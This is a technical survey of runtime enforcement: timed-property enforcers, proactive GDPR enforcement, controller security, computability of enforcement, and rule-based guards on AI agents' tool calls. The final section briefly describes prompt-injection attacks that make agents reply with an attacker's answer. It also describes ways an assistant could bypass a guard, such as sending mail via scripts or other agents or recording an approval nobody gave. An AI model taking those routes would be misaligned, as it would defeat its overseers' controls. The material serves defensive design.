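In *Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* (2016), Falcone, Jéron, Marchand and Pinisetty also allowed the enforcer to suppress actions. The enforcer still delays actions where that helps, but it suppresses an action when no delay would make that action comply. In the example, it drops the fourth write and lets the read through.

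The firm's choice of transparency condition now affects how many writes it loses. If the enforcer may shorten intervals, it releases the third write at 11, before the file closes. Otherwise, it can't release the write until 13, which is too late, so it has to drop a write that arrived and could have been released in time.

Suppression also helps when actions come in the wrong order. If two grants arrive in a row, no delay can put a return between them. A delay-only enforcer then stops producing output, whereas one that can suppress actions drops the second grant and continues when the return arrives.

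### What delay and suppression can enforce

*Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties*, an earlier version of this work, covered only safety and guarantee properties. The 2014 version constructs an enforcer for any property that a timed automaton can define. But for some properties, the enforcer outputs nothing even when its input complies, so Pinisetty and colleagues call these properties non-enforceable.

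One example property requires a request within 5 time units and a grant within 10, then repeats both deadlines, counting from the grant. A request at 3 and a grant at 7 comply. But the enforcer can't release the request at 3, because the grant may never come, and the output would then violate the property permanently. By the time the grant arrives at 7, the request's deadline has passed. Suppressing actions doesn't help either, because the output must contain both the request and the grant.

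The main distinction among timed requirements is between minimum waits, which an enforcer can satisfy by delaying events, and deadlines, which delay can break. Pinisetty and colleagues leave for future work the question of exactly which timed properties are enforceable.

| Requirement | Delay alone | Delay and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 time units between two writes | enforces it | not needed |
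| The same, and no write after time 12 | one late write blocks everything behind it | enforces it by dropping late writes |
| A request within 5 time units, then a grant within 10 | outputs nothing, even on compliant runs | no better |
| Deletion within 30 days of a user's request | can't produce a missing deletion | could only suppress the request |

To enforce the last two requirements, the enforcer must be able to produce the missing action. If it could issue the grant itself, it could release the request at 3 and then issue a grant by 10 if none had arrived. The table also assumes that the enforcer can hold every action. *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* covers the case where it can neither delay nor intercept some actions.

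### How long the calculation takes

The theory assumes that the enforcer's calculations take no time. Pinisetty and colleagues tested this assumption with TIPEX, a Python prototype. Their design has two parallel processes. One receives actions and calculates their release times, and the other releases each action when it is due. They timed the first process, which does nearly all the computation, on randomly generated runs.

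For safety properties, the enforcer's calculation took 0.8 to 0.9 milliseconds per action, whether the run had 10,000 actions or 90,000, because the enforcer can fix each action's release time as soon as the action arrives. Pinisetty and colleagues conclude that the overhead is acceptable if the rule's time limits are above 0.1 seconds, since the calculation then takes less than 1 percent of the limit.

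Enforcing guarantee properties was much slower. The enforcer has to hold everything until the required event arrives, and it recalculates the whole held sequence after each action. The average time per action rose from 33 milliseconds for runs of 100 actions to 291 milliseconds for runs of 900. In the longer runs, the last action took 683 milliseconds. The experiments did not cover properties outside these two classes, such as the alternation of grants and returns.

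### Acting before a deadline expires

A *proactive* enforcer can cause an action when a deadline approaches, even if the system does nothing. The enforcer in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) could cause and suppress actions only in response to something the system did. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a tool that can also issue commands just before each tick of the clock.

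Both enforcers use *metric first-order temporal logic*, which adds time limits to temporal operators and lets formulas refer to data such as users and files. The right to erasure under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, becomes

G ∀c, d, u (deletion_request(c, d, u) → F[0,30] delete(c, d, u)).

Whenever user u requests the deletion of data d in category c, the system must delete that data within 30 days. Suppose a user makes such a request on day 10 and the system records nothing more until day 50.

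| Day | What the system does | Days left | Enforcer's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | receives the request | 30 | none |
| 11 | nothing | 29 | none |
| 39 | nothing | 1 | none |
| 40 | nothing | 0 | delete the data before the day ends |
| 50 | uses other data | – | none |

The enforcer waits until the last possible moment to order a deletion, so it never interferes with a system that deletes the data on time by itself. The model assumes that a deletion takes effect as soon as the enforcer orders it. If deleting the data takes two days, the firm should give the enforcer a deadline of 28 days instead of 30.

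### Which events the enforcer must control

Hublet and colleagues divide events into those the enforcer can cause, those it can suppress and those it can only observe. In their case study, the enforcer could suppress data use and cause deletions and notices to users or third parties, but it could only observe consent, data collection and deletion requests.

WhyEnf works through the formula to check whether these powers are enough. To enforce "if A, then B", it must be able to suppress A or cause B. To enforce "eventually B" within a deadline, it must be able to cause B.

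| Policy | Power the enforcer needs | Result in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses data only after consent or with another legal ground | suppress the use | enforceable |
| The system deletes data within 30 days of a request | cause the deletion | enforceable |
| Third parties that received the data get a notice within 30 days of the request | cause the notice | enforceable |
| The system eventually deletes all data it collects | cause the deletion | enforceable, but not transparently |
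| The system eventually uses all data it collects | suppress the collection or cause the use | not enforceable |

The fourth policy has no deadline, but an enforcer can guarantee compliance by choosing one, such as a year, and deleting the data then. This isn't transparent, because it changes the behavior of a system that would have complied by deleting the data after two years. Hublet and colleagues prove that in their model only safety properties have transparent enforcers. The 30-day rule is a safety property because it has a deadline.

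### How fast proactive enforcement runs

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on a log from a real system, with 5,630 events over 515 days. They replayed the log at higher and higher speeds to find out when the tool would fall behind. It kept up with all six enforceable policies at up to 400,000 times the original speed. At that speed, a day of the log took about 0.2 seconds to replay, the log produced 51 events per second on average, and the longest delay before a command was 96 milliseconds. For the 30-day deletion policy, the tool kept up at 3.2 million times the original speed, with an average delay of 0.19 milliseconds and a maximum of 19 milliseconds.

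These results measure how quickly the enforcer decides. Hublet and colleagues had no access to the original system, so they couldn't test how quickly it would carry out a command. They give a condition for the whole arrangement. The time t between two clock ticks must satisfy

t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E,

where δ_S is the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, δ_C the longest time a message takes in one direction, and δ_E the enforcer's longest delay. If the system needs 50 milliseconds, each message takes 20 and the enforcer takes 96, the total is 186 milliseconds. A clock that ticks every second is then slow enough, but one that ticks every 100 milliseconds is too fast.

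WhyEnf is more expressive than EnfPoly, the tool based on the 2022 work, but it is slower. For the two policies that require no proactive commands, EnfPoly needed at most 1 millisecond, while WhyEnf's maximum delays were 15 and 96 milliseconds. Hublet and colleagues had to rewrite both policies by hand before EnfPoly could enforce them.

A newer tool, EnfGuard, narrows this gap. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) reports that it runs up to 30 times as fast as earlier work and handles at most 1,000 to 10,000 events per second on six sets of test policies and logs. EnfGuard also supports calculations over past events. For example, one of its policies requires an alert when a data center has had an unusual number of unplanned reboots within 30 minutes.

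### When the timing assumptions fail

Delays can accumulate. If a write arrives every 4 time units but the rule allows only one every 5, each write waits one unit longer than the one before. The hundred-and-first write waits 100 time units, and about 20 others are in the queue when it arrives. An enforcer that may shorten intervals can catch up once the writes become less frequent. An enforcer under Pinisetty and colleagues' original condition never catches up, because it has to preserve every later pause in full. Pinisetty and Jéron point out that a real enforcer has finite memory, and they propose a model of timed enforcement that allows for this. The firm has to decide what happens when the queue is full. If the enforcer refuses new writes, the assistant at least knows that they haven't gone through.

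An inaccurate clock can make the enforcer act too early or too late. Suppose its clock may run up to 1 percent fast or slow. To guarantee a real gap of 5 seconds, the enforcer has to wait until the clock measures 5.05 seconds. To meet a real deadline of 30 days, it has to act by the time the clock measures 29.7 days. These margins don't help if someone can reset the clock, so the enforcer should measure intervals with a counter that only moves forward and that the target can't change.

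The network can also change the spacing between writes. Pinisetty and colleagues check the rule as actions leave the enforcer and assume that they reach the receiver without delay. If one write takes a second to arrive and the next arrives instantly, two writes sent 5 seconds apart arrive 4 seconds apart. If network delays vary by up to a second, the enforcer must send writes at least 6 seconds apart to keep them at least 5 seconds apart on arrival.

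Pinisetty and colleagues also assume that holding an action doesn't change what the target does next. Many programs violate this assumption because they retry when they get no answer. Suppose the assistant repeats a write after 2 time units without a reply. It sends a write at 3 and repeats it at 5, and the enforcer releases the first copy at 6 and the second at 11. Both releases obey the spacing rule, but the database now contains the same entry twice. If the writes were payments, the supplier would be paid twice. The second copy also delays later writes, so a new write that arrives at 10 has to wait until 16.

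The firm can prevent this by giving each action an identifier that stays the same when the assistant repeats the action. The enforcer can then drop the copy. The enforcer can also answer "queued" immediately, if the assistant can handle that answer. If neither is possible, the enforcer should refuse any action it would have to hold longer than the assistant will wait.

### Industrial controllers

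Programmable logic controllers are small computers that run machinery in factories, power stations and water plants. In each cycle, a controller reads its sensors, calculates what to do and sends commands to valves, pumps or motors. An attacker who takes over a controller can cause physical damage. Halting the controller may also be dangerous, because the physical process continues without it.

In *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2020) generate enforcers for controllers that an attacker may have compromised. The designer writes the timed requirement as a regular expression, and an algorithm turns it into a restricted kind of edit automaton. The enforcer corrects or suppresses wrong commands, and it sends a correct command itself if the controller fails to send one.

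For example, suppose that when a tank is nearly full, the controller must close the inlet valve in the same cycle and keep it closed for at least five cycles. In cycle 1 the tank is nearly full, but the compromised controller sends nothing, so the enforcer sends the command to close the valve. In cycle 3 the controller sends a command to open the valve, and the enforcer suppresses it. When the controller sends the same command in cycle 6, the enforcer allows it. Holding the command from cycle 3 until cycle 6 would also satisfy the rule, but by then the tank might be nearly full again, making the old command inappropriate.

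Lanotte and colleagues prove soundness and transparency, and that a controller running with its enforcer never deadlocks or takes endless steps without letting time pass. The last two guarantees matter because a plant needs a command in every cycle. The time needed to generate an enforcer grows only polynomially, and the method extends to networks of controllers. These guarantees don't protect the plant against false sensor readings. If an attacker makes a full tank look empty, an enforcer that relies on the same sensor will let the controller open the valve.

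An enforcer that acts only once per cycle can also miss changes between cycles. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses automata that track continuously changing quantities such as distance, so the enforcer can delay or insert an action at any moment. In one example, it holds an acceleration command from time 1 until 1.29, rather than until the next tick at 2. It lets the later acceleration commands through immediately because the distance stays above the required 100.

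## Choosing between analysis in advance, monitoring and program rewriting

The enforcers described so far act while a system runs, and most use no knowledge of its code. A firm that has a program's code has two more options. It can analyze the program beforehand and refuse to run it if it might break a rule, or it can rewrite the program so that it can't. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) works out which policies each approach can enforce in principle.

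A program can be modeled as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with three tapes. The program reads its input from the first tape, works on the second, and writes to the third every action that an enforcement mechanism can observe. The first of these actions always contains the program's code, so even a mechanism that runs alongside the program can analyze that code. A policy is any division of programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so policies include both properties and hyperproperties.

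### Analysis before the program runs

*Static analysis* accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and must do so in finite time. The policies it can enforce exactly are therefore the *decidable* ones, for which some algorithm always gives a correct yes or no.

An analysis can decide in advance whether a program finishes within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, and there are only finitely many inputs of that length, so the analysis can try them all. No analysis can decide for every program whether it eventually finishes, because that is the halting problem. The analysis could still accept only programs that finish within 100 steps, but it would then reject harmless programs that take longer.

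Whether a program ever writes to the boot sector (the part of a disk that a computer starts from) is also undecidable, because a program might do a long calculation and write there only if the calculation ends. A runtime enforcer can wait until the program is about to write there and then stop it, so it doesn't have to predict whether this will happen.

### Violations that an algorithm can confirm

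A policy is *co-recursively enumerable*, or coRE, if some algorithm confirms every violation in finite time. If the program complies, the algorithm may run forever. For the boot sector policy, the algorithm runs the program on every possible input for more and more steps. It eventually finds a forbidden write if there is one, but it may never rule one out.

Hamlen and colleagues prove that every policy an EM mechanism can enforce is coRE, meaning that an algorithm can eventually detect any program that violates it. EM is Schneider's term for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and intervene before a violation, though here the intervention need not be termination. Such a mechanism needs a test that it can apply to any finite prefix of an execution. An algorithm can therefore generate all the finite prefixes that the program can produce and apply the test to each. If the program violates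 the policy, at least one prefix will fail.

Mahesh Viswanathan and Moonjoo Kim had already found this limit for monitors. According to Falcone and colleagues, Viswanathan and Kim counted a property as monitorable only if it is a safety property and an algorithm can list its bad prefixes. Three rules about sending code illustrate this definition, and all three are safety properties because the violation can't be repaired once a forbidden program is sent.

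| The assistant must never send a program that... | What an algorithm can determine | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| has more than 1,000 lines | whether any given prefix is bad | report every violation immediately |
| eventually halts | that a bad prefix is bad, by running the program until it halts | report every violation, perhaps very late |
| runs forever | that a prefix is not bad, once every program sent has halted | miss some violations forever |

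Halting enforcers have the same limit because they also act on violations that an algorithm has recognized from a finite prefix of the run. If an enforcer halts exactly the runs that break a rule, replacing "halt" with "report" turns it into a monitor for that rule. A monitor for the second rule can't be turned into an enforcer this way, because an enforcer can't wait for a late verdict before deciding whether to halt the run.

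An enforcer that may hold messages back indefinitely can escape the bound. For the third rule, it could run each program itself and release the message once the program halts. Every compliant message would eventually go out, and a program that runs forever would never leave the firm, even though no monitor could report every violation of this rule.

### Rewriting the program

A *program rewriter* takes a program M and returns a program R(M) in finite time, before either one runs. Hamlen and colleagues require two things of it, which correspond to soundness and transparency:

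- R(M) always satisfies the policy.
- If M already satisfies the policy, R(M) is equivalent to M.

Rewriting can build an enforcer into the program, an arrangement called an *inlined reference monitor*. For the boot sector policy, the rewritten program checks each step before taking it and terminates if the step would write to the boot sector.

Rewriting can also enforce some policies that are not coRE. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. A program satisfies the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. An EM mechanism that checks this by running the program both with and without the file could wait forever without confirming a violation. If one run prints a line and the other prints nothing for an hour, the second run might still print the same line later.

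A rewriter changes the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which kind it was given.

The firm may not need to rewrite the code to get this effect. Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory results automaton makes the same change at runtime by removing hidden files from a list before the program receives it. The coRE limit applies to mechanisms that intervene only after detecting an impending violation, so it does not cover this automaton, which edits every list.

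How much rewriting can do depends on which programs count as equivalent. If a rewriter R must return every compliant program M with its code unchanged, rewriting is no more powerful than static analysis, because comparing M with R(M) decides whether M complies. M complies exactly when the two are identical, since R(M) always complies and R changes only programs that violate the policy. The same argument works for any equivalence that an algorithm can check. Real rewriters usually preserve a program's behavior rather than its text, and the argument doesn't cover them because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way.

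### A policy that rewriting can't enforce

Hamlen and colleagues show that no rewriter can enforce "the program finishes on at least one input" if two programs count as equivalent when they finish on the same inputs. If such a rewriter existed, we could use it to decide whether any given program satisfies the policy.

1. Build a program M′ whose input consists of a number i and an input x for M. M′ runs M on x for i steps. It finishes if M finishes in that time, and otherwise it loops forever.
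2. Rewrite M′. The result must finish on at least one input, and we can find one by trying all inputs for more and more steps. Call it (j, y).
3. Run M on y for j steps. If it finishes, M satisfies the policy.
4. If it doesn't, then M′ loops on (j, y) while the rewritten program finishes, so the two are not equivalent. M′ must therefore have violated the policy, which means that it finishes on no input, and neither does M.

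Since no algorithm can decide this question for every program, the rewriter can't exist.

The result also helps to show that the policies that rewriting can enforce don't match any class in the *arithmetic hierarchy*, which sorts questions by how many alternating uses of "for every" and "there is" they need before an algorithm can check the rest. Decidable policies need none. A coRE policy needs one "for every", as in "for every finite prefix, the test succeeds". "The program finishes on at least one input" needs one "there is". "The program finishes on every input" needs both, since for every input there must be a number of steps after which it finishes.

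Rewriting can easily enforce some policies that are very hard to decide. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, the policy requires a program to finish on exactly the same inputs as a fixed universal program, which can run any other program. The rewriter discards whatever program it receives and returns the universal one, which enforces the policy but is useless in practice. This policy is as hard to decide as any in its class of the arithmetical hierarchy, so every class in the hierarchy that contains it also contains "the program finishes on at least one input", which rewriting can't enforce.

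| Policy | Static analysis | EM mechanism | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program finishes on at least one input | no | no | no |

An EM mechanism can enforce the first policy by running the static analysis when the program loads. Rewriting can enforce every decidable policy except the one that rejects all programs, because the rewriter would have no acceptable program to return.

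### When confirmation comes too late

Some coRE policies can't be enforced by any real EM mechanism. One reason is that the mechanism may have no suitable way to intervene. For example, if it can only terminate programs, it can't enforce a policy that forbids programs to terminate, even though an algorithm can confirm every violation.

The other reason is timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time, and lends it to another once the first announces that it has released it. The policy is that no program uses the resource after releasing it. The enforcer can block the announcement, but it can't stop a program from using the resource after the announcement. There are two ways to test for violations.

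- When a program announces a release, check whether it could ever use the resource again. This would prevent the conflict, but the question is undecidable.
- Wait for a use after a release. This is easy to check, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once.

The policy is coRE because both tests reject the same programs. But only the second test can run, and it detects the violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues therefore call it misleading to say that a real mechanism can enforce every coRE policy. They mention a proof of this kind for MaC, a tool for monitoring Java programs.

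"Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms" proposes a narrower class for EM mechanisms: the policies that are both coRE and enforceable by rewriting. The second condition helps because it applies to the rewritten program, which includes the enforcer and its interventions. The policy can then state what the enforcer cannot do, such as block a use of the resource.

### Combining analysis with a runtime enforcer

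Chabot, Khoury and Tawbi (2009), in *Generating In-Line Monitors for Rabin Automata*, prove that a halting enforcer that only has to handle the runs of one particular program can enforce strictly more requirements than one that must allow for every sequence of actions. Their method takes a model of the program and a requirement expressed as a Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs, and produces a model of the program with an enforcer built in.

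For example, suppose a program never has more than one file open and must eventually close every file it opens. This requirement is not a safety property, so an ordinary halting enforcer can't enforce it. But suppose an analysis of the code shows that the program always closes its report file and never closes its log file. The enforcer can then let the program open the report and halt it just before it opens the log. No compliant run opens the log, so the enforcer leaves all compliant runs unchanged. If the program closed the log in some runs but not in others, and those runs looked the same until the log was opened, the enforcer couldn't tell which ones to halt.

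The model has to include every run the program can produce. If it omits one in which the program fails to close the report, the guarantee is false. Including runs that can't happen is safer, but it may stop the enforcer from using the extra knowledge. The firm's assistant might propose tool calls in almost any order, so a model of it would help little unless a fixed program around the assistant restricts that order.

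Analysis can also reduce the amount of runtime checking. If it proves that part of a program can never contribute to a violation, the enforcer doesn't need to check that part. Another option is *proof-carrying code*, which moves most of the work to the program's supplier, who attaches a proof that the program complies. The firm then only has to check the proof. An algorithm can do this even for the boot sector policy, although no algorithm can decide from the code alone whether any given program complies with it.

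When a firm can use either static analysis or a runtime enforcer, practical differences may decide the choice. Hamlen and colleagues point out that static analysis doesn't slow the program down and finds problems before the program runs, whereas a runtime enforcer may have to undo a half-finished computation. But some policies are simpler to enforce at runtime, which leaves less room for programming errors. The two may also use different information, for instance if the analysis works on the source code and the enforcer works only on the compiled program.

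### Enforcers with limited memory

An enforcer also needs enough memory to distinguish histories that require different decisions. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies halting enforcers that remember which actions have occurred but not their order or number. The state of such a *shallow-history automaton* is the set H of actions it has allowed so far. When the program proposes an action a, the automaton decides from H and a alone. If it allows the action, its new state is H ∪ {a}.

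One policy that these automata can enforce sorts programs into types by what they do. In Fong's example, every type may use the console, and there are three types:

- A browser may also use the network and temporary files.
- An editor may also use the user's files and temporary files.
- A shell may also start other programs.

The enforcer allows an action a if H ∪ {a} fits at least one type. Suppose a program uses the console, then a temporary file, then the network. After the second action it could still be a browser or an editor, but after the third it can only be a browser. If it then tries to open one of the user's files, the enforcer stops it. The Chinese Wall policy also needs only a set, because its decisions depend on which companies' data a person has already seen.

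Fong proves that these automata can't enforce a policy that allows only the runs *abcd* and *badc*, along with their prefixes. The automaton's state is {*a*, *b*} after either *ab* or *ba*. It must allow *c* from that state to permit *abcd*, and *d* to permit *badc*, so it also permits the forbidden runs *abdc* and *bacd*.

A shallow-history automaton can enforce the no-send rule, even though the rule requires actions in a certain order, because H shows whether a secret read has already happened. It can't enforce the cap, because H is the same after one `pay(200)` as after two, and the assistant may make another `pay(200)` only in the first case. If each payment had its own number, the payments would count as different actions and H would contain enough information to add them up, but the automaton would no longer save memory.

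Fong assumes that all runs are finite and puts no limit on the enforcer's computing power. He arranges classes of policies by how much the enforcer must remember, from nothing to the full history. He argues that a small, well-understood class can have its own policy language, which makes mistakes less likely and may allow faster checks of whether a policy is correct.

Enforcers that hold actions back also need memory for the held actions. Danièle Beauquier, Joëlle Cohen and Ruggero Lanotte studied edit automata with finitely many states, with and without a stack. They found that those without a stack can enforce only some of the properties that a finite automaton can recognize. For example, an edit automaton without a stack can't enforce the confirmation rule if compliant runs must come out unchanged. In the run "pay, read, read, ..., confirm", it has to hold every read until the confirmation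 arrives, but its finitely many states can't record how many reads there were if the number has no limit.

A stack solves this problem when all the held actions are identical, because the enforcer can use it to count them. It doesn't work for a long mixture of reads and messages, because a stack returns the most recent item first and the enforcer has to release the actions in their original order. A queue would work if it can grow without limit.

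### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A rule can be easy to enforce but useless because of a mistake in how it was written. If no sequence of actions could violate the rule, it will never block anything, so the firm may want to check for this before relying on it. Ray shows that whether an algorithm can do this check depends on what the rule may do with its counters.

Whether a rule can ever be violated is undecidable if the rule can use two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such counters can simulate a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer that can carry out any computation. In Ray's construction, each `tick` action carries out one instruction of the machine, and the rule is violated if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell whether the rule can ever be violated would therefore solve the halting problem. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because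 the enforcer only has to follow the machine one instruction at a time and block the `tick` that would halt it.

Ray also describes a more restricted rule language for which the question is in PSPACE, and therefore decidable. The language has these main restrictions:

- Counters can only go up.
- A condition may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number, but never with another counter.
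- A rule may keep separate counters for each *key*, such as a recipient or a date, but an action can read and change only the counters of the key it names.
- The rule set is violated as soon as any one rule is, and no rule may depend on the state of another.

The ban on comparing counters is necessary because a rule could otherwise represent a counter that goes up and down by using one counter for the increases and another for the decreases. The rule could then test whether the represented value was zero by checking whether the two counters were equal.

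Many everyday rules fit within these limits, including spending caps, rate limits, a requirement to authenticate before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked permission. The revocation rule needs only a record of whether the user has revoked permission, not a counter.

### The daily cap, worked through

To enforce the firm's cap of 500 euros a day, the gate keeps a running total s of the payments it has allowed for each date. When the assistant proposes a payment of v euros, the gate checks whether s + v ≤ 500 for that date. If so, it allows the payment and adds v to s. Otherwise it blocks the payment.

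| Date | Proposed payment | s before | s + v | Decision | s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | `pay(300)` | 0 | 300 | allow | 300 |
| Monday | `pay(250)` | 300 | 550 | block | 300 |
| Monday | `pay(200)` | 300 | 500 | allow | 500 |
| Tuesday | `pay(250)` | 0 | 250 | allow | 250 |

No counter has to go down, because each date starts a new counter. Ray's own example caps the payments to each recipient separately, so its key combines the recipient with the date.

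The rule allows infinitely many dates and amounts, but two simplifications allow a finite search to check whether it can ever fire. First, the exact total stops mattering once it exceeds 500, because it can't decrease. The search can therefore treat every larger total as 501, which leaves 502 possible values, from 0 to 501. It can also treat every payment above 500 euros as a payment of 501.

Second, the search needs to consider only one date. Each date has its own counter, which payments on other dates don't affect, so if a sequence of payments breaks the cap on some date, the payments on that date break it by themselves. All dates follow the same rule, so the search can use any of them. It starts with the counter at 0, tries a payment of 501 and immediately finds a violation, so the rule can fire.

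The same search can find a mistake in a rule. Suppose someone writes a rule that forbids a payment only if, that day, the assistant has already spent more than 500 euros *and* has made no payments. The rule needs a second counter for the number of payments, but the search only has to distinguish zero from one or more, so it checks at most 2 × 502 = 1,004 combinations. The assistant can't reach any combination with a total above 500 and zero payments, so the search proves that the rule will never block anything.

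If refunds should make room for new payments under the cap, the counter must be able to go down, and the rule no longer fits Ray's restricted language. The question may still be decidable, because Ray's proof of undecidability requires two such counters. The firm can keep the rule within the language by leaving refunds out of the calculation, but this makes the cap stricter.

Because the restricted language forbids rules from depending on each other, the search can't detect that one rule makes another redundant. If a different rule already limits the assistant to four payments of 100 euros a day, the cap will never take effect, but the search still reports that it can fire.

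### Choosing an approach

A firm that uses an assistant over the internet may have no access to its code, which leaves the options that need only the assistant's actions. If the firm has the code, the choice depends on the rule and on how much change or rejection the firm can tolerate.

| Approach | Access to code | Memory at runtime | Strength of guarantee | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | needed, before the program starts | none | covers every run in advance, but is exact only for decidable policies | rejects harmless programs when the policy is undecidable |
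| Halting enforcer or gate | not needed | enough to apply the rule | prevents violations of safety properties if it can recognize a bad prefix in time and stop the action that completes it | a check before each relevant action, and sometimes half-finished work |
| Halting enforcer that remembers only which actions occurred | not needed | one set of past actions | the same, but only for rules that don't depend on the order or number of past actions | can't enforce a cap on repeated payments |
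| Enforcer that holds actions back | not needed | a buffer that may grow without limit | covers response properties, if the actions can wait | delays, and a policy for a full buffer |
| Halting enforcer with a model of the program | needed, or a reliable model | enough to apply the rule and follow the model | covers some properties that are not safety properties, for that program only | a new analysis whenever the program changes |
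| Rewriting | needed, with permission to change it | enough for any checks it inserts | covers some policies that no EM mechanism can enforce | a precise definition of equivalent programs, and slower execution if it inserts checks |

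## Putting an enforcer in front of an AI agent's tool calls

When an AI agent makes a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model. An enforcer placed between the model and the tools treats each call as a proposed action and doesn't need information about why the model proposed it.

To set up such an enforcer, the firm has to list the tools and their commit points, write its rules in terms of the history of calls, decide what happens after a refusal, and make sure no effect can bypass the enforcer.

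### Listing the tools

The list should include everything through which the assistant can have an effect, including its replies.

| Channel | Last chance to intervene | What the enforcer can check by then |
|---|---|---|
| `pay` | before the bank executes the order | payee, amount and earlier calls |
| `send` | before the message leaves the mail server | recipient, text and earlier calls |
| `read` | before the contents reach the model | the file name, then the contents |
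| `run_script` | before the script starts | the script's text, but not everything it will do |
| Reply to the user | before the user sees it | the text |

A `read` passes through the interface first as a proposal and then as a result. ContrAgent, the enforcer that Xiao and colleagues built, also checks results and can withhold them from the model. The firm could therefore enforce "the assistant must never receive personal data" if the enforcer can recognize personal data. Withholding a result does not undo anything the tool has already done.

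Scripts are harder to control because a single call can read, send and pay. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that works from a record of tool calls and cannot observe computation inside an opaque script. The firm can replace the script tool with several narrow tools, or run scripts without network access or passwords.

Replies belong on the list because some attacks need no tool. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and 82 percent of those that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it reply with the attacker's answer.

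### Writing rules over the history of calls

The simplest rules, such as "block any payment above 500 euros", concern the current call. AgentSpec, a rule language by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, suits such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, and some can also use the history.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier and on data stored elsewhere. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose agent may look up an order only after it has successfully called a tool that finds the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. The history of tool calls may not show who owns the order, so the paper's system, Agent-C, also queries the shop's database.

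Agent-C translates the rules and the history into a logical formula. A solver then adds the proposed call to the history and checks whether any continuation would satisfy the rules. Agent-C allows the call only if the solver finds that one exists, so it also refuses the call if the solver runs out of time.

A rule may also need to follow one piece of data through several calls. Li and colleagues give an example from driving software, based on a recorded run. One step estimates how the camera moved, and a later step uses this estimate to find moving objects. The rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validated only the final output. Each call looked fine on its own, but the run broke the rule. In VIGIL, the rule contains a variable x, and any call that uses x must come after a call that validated the same x. VIGIL checks each rule with one solver query,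 which also identifies the call responsible if the run breaks the rule.

When several agents work at once, their events may have no single order. FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which events may have influenced which others. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, even if different agents read them. As in information-flow control, FORGE treats anything a model writes as dependent on every message in that model's history, so it can block harmless emails.

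| System | What its rules can use | What happens to a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | the current context and some of the history | the response named in the rule |
| Agent-C | the order of calls, their arguments, earlier results and stored data | the model generates another call |
| VIGIL | the order of calls, and data shared between them | blocked, after which the deployment halts, asks the user or rolls back |
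| FORGE | everything that may have influenced the call, across agents | blocked, with an explanation to the agent |
| ContrAgent | the order and number of calls, their arguments and results | blocked, redirected or passed to a person |

ContrAgent also separates what a rule requires of the agent from what the rule assumes about the environment. For example, if a refund rule assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, the report on a failed session shows whether the service or the agent was at fault.

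### Deciding what happens after a refusal

The simplest response is to block the call and tell the agent why. ContrAgent's message names the rule and can suggest a next step, such as checking the refund policy first, but the agent might not follow it. In one set of healthcare tasks, the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed fell from 90 to 83 percent because it did not try again after receiving the message.

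Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. With an open-weight model, it can discard only the faulty part of the output and continue from there. Companies that host closed models usually don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on retail tasks with a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. When prompted again, the model completed 37 percent of tasks instead of 42 percent and generated an average of 600 tokens per request instead of 359. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C stops trying and adds an error message to the history.

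The enforcer can also rewrite a call. The rewritten call has to pass the same checks, and the enforcer has to tell the assistant about the change. If the enforcer silently reduced a payment from 600 to 500 euros, the assistant would assume it had paid the invoice in full.

Asking a person works if the action can wait. The approval should apply to one payee and one amount, so that the assistant can't use an approval for 40 euros to pay 4,000. It should also come through a channel that the assistant can't write to. Kamath and colleagues added a tool to their benchmark that only records the user's approval. If the firm's assistant could call such a tool, it could mistakenly record an approval that nobody gave and so satisfy the approval rule.

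When ContrAgent refuses a call, it rolls back the call and any changes to its counters, so the call stays out of the history it uses for later decisions.

### Closing the other routes

FORGE's guarantee, like a security automaton's, depends on every relevant action reaching the enforcer before it takes effect. The enforcer's facts about the system must also be accurate.

An assistant that can't send a forbidden email through the mail tool might send it from a script or ask another agent to do it. The firm can prevent much of this by keeping passwords and keys away from the assistant. FORGE can add a key to a web request after approving it. If the bank accepts only requests with that key, it will reject those a script sends to it directly.

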